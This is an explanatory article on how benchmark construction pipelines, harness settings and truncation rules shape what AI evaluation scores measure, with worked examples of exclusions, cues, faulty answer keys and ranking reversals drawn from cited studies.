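# How tool limits in benchmark construction shape what AI evaluations measure

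## How a benchmark is built and which tools are used

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of test tasks with a rule for scoring a model's responses. Researchers run several models on the same collection and compare the results, and developers quote those results when they release a model. Regulators have started to use benchmarks too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, points out that under the EU AI Act, benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk.

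An *item* is a single scored unit of a benchmark, such as a question, a prompt or a coding task. Each item has an *answer key*, which is the stored answer, label or set of tests used to decide whether a response counts as correct. In the simplest case, a model's *score* is the share of items it gets right. The *construct* is the ability or behaviour that the builders want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as an illustration. In GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the key to each item is a number, and the score is based on exact matches.

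*Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use, a definition based on NCME's *Assessment Glossary* for educational measurement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* stresses that in AI, too, validity belongs to the interpretation and not to the test alone. The same items may therefore support the claim "this model refuses crude requests for weapons" but not the claim "this model is safe".

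### From forum posts to test items

Some builders write every item by hand. Many others start with far more text than they need and narrow it down through a *construction pipeline*, a sequence of mostly automated steps. Suppose a team wants to test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests but still helps with harmless ones that look similar. The team decides to collect real requests from public web forums. The table shows, with invented numbers, what happens to these posts at each step of the pipeline.

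| Step | What drops out | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | nothing yet | 200,000 |
| Parse | posts without readable text | 170,000 |
| Cut to length | very short and very long posts | 150,000 |
| Remove duplicates | copies and close copies | 90,000 |
| Filter by classifier | posts that the classifier marks as unsuitable | 12,000 |
| Screen by hand | posts beyond the budget, posts that readers reject | 1,100 |
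| Rewrite | requests whose meaning changed on the way | 1,000 |
| Label | requests on which the labellers disagree | 850 |
| Make gradable | requests whose responses software cannot score reliably | 600 |
| Release | surplus requests, to balance the two classes | 500 |

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give sound advice about digital privacy, safety and security. The team started with a dataset of three million posts and turned Reddit posts on these topics into 450 questions.

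The 200,000 forum posts are the *source pool*, meaning all candidate items before the team removes any. The pool is already selective, because the team can only use forums whose archives it is allowed to download, and a keyword search has probably picked the posts. Such a search misses people who asked for the same thing in slang. A program called a parser then turns the stored web pages into plain text and removes menus, signatures and markup. It gets no text from a question in a screenshot, and a reply may make no sense without the thread above it. Meiklejohn and colleagues accepted only pure-text posts that a model could answer in a single turn.

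Length is the next constraint, and builders usually count it in *tokens*, the pieces into which a language model splits text. A token can be a single character or a whole word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives about four characters per token for Gemini models, and 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. A model's *context window* is the number of tokens it can handle in one request, including its output. Anthropic lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5, enough for several novels and far more than any forum post. But builders also send their candidates through smaller and cheaper models, and they pay for every token, so they set their own limits. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) drew on three public collections of chatbot conversations and kept only prompts of more than 16 and fewer than 4,096 tokens. By Google's estimate, 16 tokens is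 ten to thirteen words, so the lower limit excludes short questions such as "How do I pick a lock?"

Forums are full of repeated posts. Exact copies are easy to find, but to find close copies the team needs a measure of similarity and a threshold above which two posts count as the same. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, used the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together, and dropped one of any pair above 0.8. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark of harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same request, used ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and set its threshold at 0.7. For example, "how do I pick a door lock" and "how do I pick a car lock" share six of eight different words, which gives a Jaccard value of 0.75,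 so the first rule keeps both. Their ROUGE-L value is six sevenths, or 0.86, so the second rule removes one. Either result could be right, depending on the construct the benchmark is meant to measure, but a threshold is applied without regard to that construct. Some builders skip this step. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 672 programming benchmarks (572 elsewhere in the paper) and found that 67.1% had not removed duplicates or did not mention it.

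Most of the remaining 90,000 posts contain no request that the team could use. No one can read them all, so the team uses a *classifier*, a model that sorts texts into classes. Recall and precision measure its errors. Recall is the share of suitable posts that it lets through, and precision is the share of the posts it lets through that are suitable. Suppose 10,000 of the 90,000 posts are suitable. With a recall of 90% and a precision of 75%, the classifier passes 12,000 posts, of which 9,000 are suitable. The other 3,000 will waste the readers' time, but the readers will catch most of them. Nobody will look again at the 1,000 suitable posts that the classifier rejected.

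Classifiers used to select data make errors. *Students' Perceptions of Peer Grading* (2026) used a fine-tuned language model to pick relevant text from Reddit, with a recall of 98.5% and a precision of 66.0%. That trade-off is sensible when people check the output afterwards. Errors are harder to judge in safety work, because the classifier's definition of harm may differ from the benchmark's. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, over the 440 base prompts of SORRY-Bench, an existing collection of unsafe requests. It marked 353 as unsafe, and the finished benchmark excludes the other 87. The classifier may have missed them, or its list of harms may be narrower than the one behind SORRY-Bench.

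Next, people read the posts. A hundred hours of paid reading covers 1,500 posts if two readers spend two minutes each on every post, so the team draws 1,500 of its 12,000 posts at random, and the readers keep 1,100. The draw discards seven posts in eight but does little damage, because a random sample roughly preserves the original mix. The classifier discarded about the same share but chose by content, so the size of a cut is a poor guide to the harm it does. Meiklejohn and colleagues also drew at random, taking 100 posts for each of nine topics and ending with 50 per topic. One researcher voted on each post, a second reviewed every "yes", and a single "no" was enough to exclude a post. Among other things, they excluded posts that only vented, posts about obsolete technology, and posts that didn't fit their less tangible sense of what makes a good question.

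Annotators also disagree with one another. For *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), a benchmark of indirect and playful Chinese online comments, annotators screened more than 12,000 candidates and kept 3,200. To save labour, a classifier had first ranked the candidates by how promising they were. In two checks of 200 records each, a second annotator made the same decision in 86.0% and 89.5% of cases, so a different annotator would have made the opposite decision about one time in eight.

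A forum post can seldom be used as a prompt unchanged, because it greets the group, relies on the forum's name for context and may identify its author. Our invented team uses a language model to rewrite the posts and checks by hand that the meaning is the same. Meiklejohn and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then corrected each question themselves. They wanted to protect the original authors and to keep models from recognising posts they had seen in training. On average, the new wording shared only 4% of its three-word sequences with the old. The drawback is that a single model has influenced the style of every item.

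To produce the answer key, two people label each request as harmful, meaning the model should refuse, or harmless, meaning it should help. The team drops the 150 requests on which they disagree, but these are the borderline cases that the benchmark was supposed to be about. Answer keys can also be wrong without any disagreement between labellers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of simple questions in families of variants, kept 251 families whose main question at least three of four people could solve. A closer audit then removed 115 of them because the wording was ambiguous, a variant had drifted from the original or the stored answer was inaccurate. Cao and colleagues found no quality check of any kind in about 46% of the code benchmarks they surveyed.

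The last requirement is a score that a machine can compute. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money, as most are. For refusals, the simplest grader searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that". It fails on responses that decline the dangerous half of a request and answer the rest, so the team removes 250 requests that tend to draw such responses. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns about this kind of selection, in which the decision to automate favours constructs that a machine can score easily over the ones that evaluators care about.

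A more expensive method is to write separate grading criteria for each question. Meiklejohn and colleagues did this for all 450 of their questions, made each criterion worth one to five points, and had a model decide which criteria a response met. The model's total scores correlated with the experts' at 0.85. The correlation was 0.96 for factual criteria and 0.78 for criteria about delivery, such as tone, which is the hardest part of good advice to write down.

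After a final balancing step, the released benchmark contains 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests, or one request for every 400 posts in the pool. Ratios in real benchmarks vary widely. *SafeRBench* (2025) reduced 24,750 harmful queries to 1,128, about one in 22. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* took 68 of its final 200 prompts from 19,829 real chat messages that two moderation tools had both flagged, or one in 290. For *HelpBench*, the ratio is one in 6,700. Users download the items and the key, but usually not the 199,500 rejected posts. They would need those posts to audit the construction or to spot a *construction artifact*, a property of the items that comes from the pipeline rather than the construct. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical studies and report that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark dataset was made.

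### How builders choose and justify their items

The broadest evidence on actual practice comes from Bean and colleagues, who had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a small language model cut them to 522, and the experts rejected another 77. The team tested the model's decisions on 50 papers and reports a precision of 80% and a recall of 89%. The recall figure is based on nine relevant papers, of which the model found eight, so the true share of missed papers could be much smaller or larger. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect). The percentages that follow are therefore approximate, and they cover conference papers up to 2024, not the benchmarks that companies publish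 on their own.

Builders most often wrote new items by hand (43.3% of benchmarks) or reused items from existing benchmarks (42.6%). Human exams and other ready-made sources supplied items in 38.2% of benchmarks, and language models supplied them in 31.2%. These categories overlap because two thirds of the benchmarks mixed their sources. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Most benchmarks (81.3%) used exact matching, which software can check, for at least part of the score, while 13.0% used human ratings. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measures its construct.

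Bean and colleagues also examined how benchmark builders chose their items from all those they could have used. They found that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on *convenience sampling*, which means taking items from whatever dataset is readily available, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. The total is 39.3%, although the review's own recommendations cite only the 27.0%. Random sampling from a defined set of tasks played some part in 17.1% and was the only method in 7.0%. Targeted sampling, in which the builders decide what kinds of task they want and pick items for each, was more common (55.2%, at least in part), as was selection by fixed criteria (46.2%), the method used in most steps of the forum example.

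Convenience sampling does no harm when the claim is only about the dataset being sampled. Questions from a medical licensing exam, for example, are a fair basis for claiming that a model would pass that exam. Sampling this way becomes a problem when the claim is broader than the source. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The problem writers choose numbers that students can handle on paper, so a high score on a benchmark that reuses these problems is weak evidence that a model can do the same mathematics with more difficult numbers.

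## What a construction artifact is

A *construction artifact* is a property of the released items that comes from the pipeline rather than the construct and can change scores. For example, AIME problems have easy numbers because calculators are banned, and a model that does well on them may do worse when the numbers are harder.

Construction artifacts come in three kinds. An *exclusion* is a missing part of the intended population. In ogbl-citation2, models predict which papers a scientific paper cites. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, worked out from the released files that the benchmark tests only 2019 papers with at least six references in the dataset, which leaves out about one in five papers from that year.

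A *cue* is a surface feature that predicts the answer key. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and soda can. A model can choose the right answer, soda can, without seeing the question, because soda is the only drink listed.

A *faulty item* has a wrong answer key, or question text that no longer determines an answer. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found a question in the cybersecurity benchmark RedSage-Bench that asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and a 32-byte payload. The stored answer is 60 bytes, but the correct answer is 52. A forum question about a screenshot is also faulty if the parser dropped the screenshot, because nobody can answer the question without it.

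A faulty item can be caught by checking that item alone. A cue shows up only across many items, each of which may be sound, and an exclusion doesn't show up in the released items. This may be why exclusions get less attention. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives erroneous items, spurious correlations and unintended shortcuts as examples of what can distort a benchmark, but not missing items.

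### Contamination, annotators and the harness

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in a model's training data. It depends on the model as well as the benchmark, because the same 500 items can be contaminated for a model trained this year and clean for one trained before their release. A construction artifact, by contrast, is in the items whichever model is tested. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that contamination mostly raises scores and rarely changes how models rank. Balepur and colleagues also found that models tend to score higher on questions that appear online and lower on badly written ones. In the benchmark TruthfulQA, 47% of the questions appear online.

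The way a benchmark is built can affect the risk of contamination. Copying questions from the web raises the risk, and the HelpBench team rewrote its Reddit posts partly to prevent contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that agents that can search the web may also find the answers during the test, which definitions based on training data don't cover.

Researchers first studied cues closely in datasets written by paid crowd workers. Two of these, SNLI and MultiNLI, test *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. Workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It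 chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, even though the label is supposed to depend on the premise. Always guessing the most common label gives about 35%.

The workers had taken shortcuts. Many contradicted the premise by adding a word like "nobody" or "never", and many wrote hypotheses that follow from the premise by replacing a specific word with a general one. SNLI's instructions probably contributed to this. Their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became strong signs that a hypothesis follows. The best of three inference models the team tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the simple classifier had solved and 72.7% on the rest.

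Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns "annotation artifacts". The term construction artifact is broader because it also covers cues that don't come from annotators, such as those left by software. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers can also guess labels from the hypothesis alone when language models write the items. Some builders now run this check on their own data before release. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, models without the premise scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

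Removing one cue can create another. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a builder deletes every contradiction containing the word "no", then "no" becomes a sign that the hypothesis does *not* contradict the premise. The new cue comes from the builder's deletion rather than from the annotators.

Scores also depend on the *evaluation harness*, the software that prompts a model, reads its response and computes the score. Berriche and colleagues write the score S of a model m as a chain of steps:

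S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The chain starts from the inside with D, the dataset. P turns its items into prompts, and I, the inference step, runs the model on those prompts with settings such as a length limit. E extracts and scores the answers, and A combines the results into one number. Construction artifacts are in D, and harness effects come from the other four steps. A researcher can tell them apart by keeping the items fixed, changing another step and checking whether the score changes.

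The team did this with ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The largest effect of an inference setting was in RedSage-Bench, whose harness stops a response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, with the first line break during the reasoning, so every response was empty and the model scored 0.0%. With the stop removed and enough room to finish, it scored 85.9% on the same questions.

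Other failures were just as mechanical. SecEval allows five tokens per answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. All 2,189 requests returned error messages, which the harness searched for the letters A to D, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. CyberMetric asks for answers in the form "ANSWER: X", and Gemma-4 copied the X literally on 404 of 500 questions. One CTI-Bench task excludes unreadable responses from the score, so Gemma-4 scored 100% with two readable answers out of 1,000. Length limits also distort scores outside cybersecurity. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the word problems of GSM8K was 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with 1,024.

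When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks with the same harness, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. The new order isn't necessarily the correct one, since the team also had to make debatable choices, for example about partial credit. But an auditor who finds a suspicious score has to rule out the harness as the cause before attributing the score to the items.

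Faults in a benchmark's questions are sometimes hard to separate from faults in its prompt. SecEval's standard prompt asks for "the correct answers", but some of its questions are worded as if only one option is right. On the 927 questions with several right answers, eight models gave a single letter 10% to 33% of the time and got no credit. A clearer prompt or clearer questions might fix this, so the fault lies in how the two fit together.

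### The argument that exclusion misleads

The argument has three premises:

1. A construction step removes part of the population that a claim is about.
2. Models compare differently on the removed part than on the part that is left.
3. Readers take the result to cover the whole population.

If all three premises are true, readers misjudge how far one model is ahead of another and may even choose the wrong model. If any premise is false, this harm doesn't occur. A random draw from the pool makes the first premise true, but the second is then true only by chance. A clear statement of what is missing can make the third false.

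The second premise is the hardest to check because the evidence is in the missing items. Collecting more items in the same way doesn't help. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) tested estimates from selectively labelled data and found that the bias stayed as the sample grew. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The labelled data also can't confirm a statistical correction for the selection, because the correction depends on assumptions about the unlabelled data.

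The second premise also has to be true by a large enough margin. Let D be one model's lead over another in percentage points, and W the share of the population that a step removed. The average over all items is a weighted average of the two parts, so

D_target = (1 − W) · D_kept + W · D_removed

Suppose a step removes 60% of the items, and model A leads model B by 3 points on the rest. A's lead on the whole population is then 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × D_removed, or 1.2 + 0.6 × D_removed, where D_removed is A's lead on the removed items. The order reverses only if A trails by more than 2 points on the removed items, which means its lead must be more than 5 points lower there than on the kept items. Li calls this 5-point figure the break-even, and it equals the lead on the kept items divided by W, the share of items removed (3 / 0.6).

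W includes only items that belong to the intended population. In the forum example, the classifier wrongly rejected 1,000 of 10,000 suitable posts, so W for that step is 0.1. It is not 199,500 out of 200,000, because most of the rejected posts contained no usable request. With W at 0.1, a 3-point lead reverses only if the leader trails by more than 27 points on the 1,000 wrongly rejected posts, which is possible but would need a good explanation.

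Removing even a small share of items can leave the ranking uncertain. In the worst case, the leader fails every removed item and its rival solves them all, which makes D_removed −100. Removing 3% of the population is then enough to undo a 3-point lead. The formula gives the D_removed that would undo a lead, but finding the actual value requires data on the removed items.

### What fixed rules leave out

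Li collected such data for rules that don't depend on any model's answers, such as a minimum number of references. The audit covered ten widely reused benchmarks for knowledge graphs, links between papers or authors, recommendation and search. Seven could be compared with the populations they were drawn from, and each left out between a fifth and nearly all of its population. For the other three, the original population was unavailable. The study also covers filters that do depend on models' answers, where the result also varies with the models chosen.

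| Benchmark | Unit that the benchmark evaluates | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|
| ogbl-citation2 | paper from 2019 | 20.25% |
| WN18RR | word sense | 63.36% |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | search topic | 73.00% |
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | search topic | 78.50% |
| YAGO3-10 | entity in a knowledge graph | 95.40% |
| Gowalla | pair of user and item | 99.11% |
| Amazon-Book | pair of user and item | 99.97% |

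The rows count different things and aren't a ranking of quality. The figures for the recommendation benchmarks are so high partly because they count user-item pairs, and a rule that keeps one user in ten and one item in ten keeps only one pair in a hundred.

A large exclusion can also be well documented. Gowalla's stated rule, that every user and item needs at least ten interactions, reproduces the released data almost exactly. The six-reference rule of ogbl-citation2 excludes the least of the seven, but Li found no mention of it in the sources searched. Five of the ten benchmarks had restrictions that their documentation didn't fully describe. The worst match was WN18RR, whose entities come from an older benchmark. The rule stated for that benchmark selects a set of entities with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.149 to the actual set.

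The audit supports the first premise for these benchmarks, but Li chose them because researchers often reuse them, so the figures may not be typical. None of the ten benchmarks tests a chatbot. Testing the second premise required an experiment, which WN18RR made possible. WN18RR is built from WordNet, a public database of English word senses and the relations between them. In each test query, a model receives a word sense and a relation, such as "is a kind of", and ranks all the word senses in the benchmark as possible answers. The exclusion therefore removes candidate answers within each query, not whole queries.

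Li added the 71,094 missing word senses back to the benchmark's 41,105. Five models and a simple baseline that ranks word senses by how often they appear in the training data then answered the same test queries with and without the extra candidates. The main metric was AUC, the share of wrong candidates that a model ranks below the right one. Like a lead over whole items, AUC can be split into one part for the kept candidates and one for the removed candidates, provided the two parts are weighted correctly in each query.

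One of the 15 pairs of models changed order. DistMult led ConvE by 0.57 points on the benchmark's own candidates but trailed by 1.04 points on the full set. The gap between the two models shifted by 2.53 points between the kept and removed candidates, well above the 0.90 points that would have left them tied on the full set.

This one reversal is fragile. It disappeared when Li reweighted the removed word senses to match the kept ones in number of relations, so it depends on how much weight rare word senses get. It also disappeared under another common metric, the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank of the right answer. DistMult leads on both sets by that metric. Its original lead was statistically clear in only two of five training runs, and the confidence intervals don't correct for the 15 comparisons.

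The formula for D_target doesn't work for the mean reciprocal rank when a rule removes candidates. If one kept and one removed candidate both rank above the right answer, that answer is second within each part but third overall. Its reciprocal rank is one half in each part and one third overall, so the overall value can't be an average of the parts. The choice of metric mattered more than the exclusion in this experiment. On the benchmark's own candidates, the two metrics put six of the 15 pairs in opposite orders.

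Other comparisons give mixed results. SWE-bench Lite keeps 300 of SWE-bench's 2,294 programming tasks, chosen by a rule about their scope. Li compared 276 pairs of systems on both sets and found that four changed order, which is within the range of one to nine for random subsets of the same size. But in Li's earlier work on predicting where proteins undergo chemical changes, an improvement on the benchmark's negative examples became a disadvantage on reconstructed ones in seven of eight tasks. The size of an exclusion alone wouldn't have predicted either result.

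### Two hard cases

The first hard case is a restriction that the builders declare. HelpBench covers only plain-text questions, so questions with screenshots fall outside the population the team set out to cover. Their absence becomes an exclusion when someone cites the score as evidence about privacy advice in general. Whether a benchmark has an exclusion therefore depends on the claim the score is used to support, just as validity does.

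This arguably lets builders off too easily, since they could state a narrow scope in an appendix and still give the benchmark a grand name. The statement only protects readers who see it. The SecBench paper reports 47,910 cybersecurity questions, but the builders released only 3,000 of them, of which 661 are in English. Berriche and colleagues scored models on these 661 and explain why, but anyone who copies the result into a column headed "SecBench" drops the explanation. The stated scope also has to be accurate. Descriptions of YAGO3-10 mention entities with at least ten relations, but the released data fit a stricter rule much better, in which both entities in a fact must have at least ten facts.

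The second hard case is a feature that predicts the label because it is relevant to the label. *Competency Problems* (2021) takes the strictest view, that in language understanding *every* simple correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. On this view, no word on its own should make one label more likely than another, because a word's meaning depends on its context. A model that can guess labels from single words hasn't shown that it understands how words combine.

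Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with the example "the pizza was amazing". In a set of restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive labels. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Only the correlation with "pizza" is a quirk of the data. Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show that at least one word predicts the label unless the data are perfectly balanced, with negation in exactly half of the positive and half of the negative sentences. Real language is almost never that balanced, so a correlation alone doesn't prove an artifact, and someone who knows the subject has to judge whether it is one.

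*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes the distinction more precise with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. Both are low for a director's name in a film review. For "not" in a contradiction, necessity is high and sufficiency is low, because a reader needs the word to find the label but can't rely on it alone.

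The director's name is clearly a cue if it predicts the key. The word "not" in SNLI is harder to classify. Even in an unbiased sample of sentence pairs, negation would correlate with contradiction to some extent, and the crowd workers' habits strengthened the correlation. Only that increase is a construction artifact, and measuring it requires knowing how strong the correlation is in the intended population. The soda can item is also hard to classify. Balepur and colleagues note that a model might also infer the question from the other three options, none of which belongs in ordinary recycling. It would then be using knowledge that the item is supposed to test, so a right answer without the question doesn't prove that the item contains a cue.

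To test whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature, such as the director's name, researchers can simply change it and see whether the model's answer changes. If the feature is relevant, the answer *should* change, so researchers instead need items that share the feature but have different labels, and writing such items brings in new features. Joshi and colleagues show this with word overlap, since a hypothesis that repeats the words of its premise often follows from it, but not always. They tested a model trained on MultiNLI on high-overlap pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow. It got 93.6% right on the pairs from MultiNLI and 56.2% on those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs also require understanding passive sentences and words like "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI, so part of the gap may not be due to overlap.

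## Context limits, truncation and chunking

Before a benchmark item produces a score, a model labels or filters it, a person checks it, the model under test responds to it, and often another model judges the response. The text may be too long for any of them to take in whole. The small models that builders use for bulk work often accept only short inputs. UniXcoder, a common baseline for finding security flaws in code, accepts at most 1,024 tokens, according to *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

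Time limits how much people can review. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) had two security researchers check 300 pieces of code. Each researcher had 15 minutes to decide on each piece, and the work still took more than 150 hours. Judge models face some of the longest texts, because the record of an AI agent at work contains every command and its output. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead gave their judges a digest of each record, with a list of all tool calls and errors.

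Most builders use *truncation* or *chunking* instead of writing digests. Truncation drops the text beyond a length limit, while chunking cuts a long document, program or record into units and treats each one separately.

### What the common rules lose

The simplest truncation rule keeps the start of the text. This works for news articles, which put the main facts first, but fails when the harmful request is in the last message of a conversation or the damage occurs at the end of an agent's record.

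Many builders therefore keep both ends of a prompt and drop the middle. This protects the instructions at the top and the question at the bottom, but the evidence is often in between. One argument for dropping the middle is that models use information there less reliably when the text is long. Arjmandi (2026) replies in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* that a passage can be hard to use and still contain the answer.

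A builder can also discard long items, as length filters on safety prompts do. Every remaining item is then complete, but the benchmark no longer tests long ones. The K-Bench results suggest that this can affect comparisons between models. Brueckner and colleagues sorted real requests to a scientific assistant by length. From the shortest quarter (median 96 bytes) to the longest (median 6,217 bytes), the average score fell by 0.8 points out of ten for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.4 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Without the long requests, the gap between the two models would look smaller.

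The effect of truncation also depends on whether the labeller, the model or both get the shortened text. Suppose a document ends with instructions for building a weapon. If only the labeller gets the shortened text, the answer key will be "harmless", and a model that reads the whole document and refuses will be marked wrong. If only the model gets it, the key will be "harmful", but the model can't see the instructions that make it so. The item is faulty in either case. If both get the same shortened text, the key fits the item, but the item no longer tests whether a model can handle the long document.

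Truncation is more likely to remove necessary evidence when a question combines several facts. Suppose a document has 40,000 tokens and the model receives 8,000 of them. A short passage that is equally likely to be anywhere in the document has an 8,000 / 40,000 = 20% chance of being included, whichever part the truncation rule keeps. If the answer requires two passages in independent places, the chance that both are included is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In general, if the model receives a share r of the document and the answer requires k such passages, the chance that all of them are included is r to the power of k.

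Longer passages are slightly less likely to survive whole, because the cut can split them. A 1,000-token passage survives whole 18% of the time if the rule keeps the first 8,000 tokens, and 15% if it keeps 4,000 at each end, which adds a second point where a passage can be split. Passages are also rarely independent. Two facts in the same paragraph nearly always survive or disappear together, which raises the chance of keeping both from 4% towards 20%.

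Lost evidence lowers scores, and it also brings models closer together. Let s be the share of items whose evidence survives, a a model's accuracy on those items, and g its accuracy when it has to guess:

score = s · a + (1 − s) · g

With four answer options, g is about 25%. If s is 20%, a model with 90% accuracy on intact items scores 38%, and one with 60% accuracy scores 32%. The 30-point lead shrinks to 6 points, which could easily be indistinguishable from noise on a small benchmark.

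### Removing only the irrelevant text

When a score drops after truncation, the cut may have removed the evidence for the answer, or the model may have needed more text around that evidence. To separate these causes, Arjmandi shortened the same samples to 75%, 50% and 25% of their original length using two methods, and compared the scores with those on the full text. The naive cut keeps equal amounts from the start and the end. The *distractor-aware* cut identifies the text that determines the answer and removes only other text, the distractors.

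This requires benchmarks in which software can find the relevant text. BABILong hides simple statements about people and objects, such as who went to the kitchen, in long passages from books. GraphWalks lists the connections in a network, and the model has to search outwards from a starting point. MRCR v2 contains a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. Arjmandi used 240 samples from BABILong and 50 from each of the other two. The table shows how often the relevant text survived the naive cut.

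| What has to survive | 75% kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong: every hidden statement | 7.9% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| GraphWalks: enough connections to give the right answer | 38% | 24% | 26% |
| MRCR v2: the request and reply in question | 74% | 52% | 26% |

The MRCR figures almost exactly match the calculated values for a single passage. The BABILong figures are low because the measure is strict. A question may depend on only one or two of the hidden statements, so the answer survived more often than 0.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 still answered 30.8% of questions correctly at that level, though some of those answers may have been guesses.

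Arjmandi tested three Claude models on all the benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 on BABILong and GraphWalks. The next table gives the change in score, in points out of 100, when the text was cut to 25%.

| Benchmark | Cut | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | naive | −13.8 | −17.5 | −43.3 | −61.3 |
| BABILong | distractor-aware | +8.3 | +10.4 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
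| GraphWalks | naive | −35.2 | −42.7 | −40.7 | −39.7 |
| GraphWalks | distractor-aware | +8.3 | 0.0 | −4.1 | +4.0 |
| MRCR v2 | naive | −8.8 | −65.5 | −56.5 | not tested |
| MRCR v2 | distractor-aware | +19.8 | −11.2 | −6.0 | not tested |

On BABILong and GraphWalks, all eight losses from the naive cut are statistically clear after correction for multiple comparisons. The distractor-aware cut caused no clear loss on either benchmark, and it clearly helped the two weaker models on BABILong. The naive cut also narrowed the gaps between the models' scores, as the formula predicts. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 20.4 points on the full BABILong texts and by 2.5 points after the naive cut.

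However, the test's design accounts for part of the difference between the two cuts. A quarter of the BABILong samples contain only the statements and no book text. The distractor-aware cut has nothing to remove from these, so a sample "cut to 25%" keeps its full length, while the naive cut can only remove statements. In one such group, Opus 4.7 scored 90% after the distractor-aware cut and 10% after the naive one. Irrelevant text is also hard to define. Sonnet 4.6 clearly lost points on MRCR v2 even though the request and reply were intact. Arjmandi attributes this loss to other parts of the conversation that the definition missed.

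The fourth benchmark, Oolong, served as a control. It asks which label is most or least frequent in a long list, so every entry matters and there are no distractors. Arjmandi therefore recomputed the correct answer from the remaining entries after each cut. With only 25% of the text left, the three Claude models' scores changed by between −5.5 and +2.7 points, and none of the changes is statistically clear. These results are consistent with truncation doing little harm here as long as the answer key matches the shortened text. They don't show that removing entries damages accuracy however it is done, as Arjmandi concludes.

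Without the recomputation, the answer keys would often have been wrong, because the original answer was still correct for only 73% of samples cut to 25% of their length. Even on uncut texts, the recomputed answer matched the stored one only 94% of the time, so at least one set of answers must contain errors.

All four benchmarks are synthetic, and the typical input in the three with distractors had between 7,000 and 68,000 tokens. In a collection of court files or medical records, nobody has marked the relevant passages. A builder would have to read the long texts to find them before making a distractor-aware cut, even though the cut was meant to avoid that reading.

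### Runs that reach a limit

An agent's commands and their results fill much of its context window. Even a run that starts with a short request can therefore be truncated, and the benchmark builder has to decide whether to count it.

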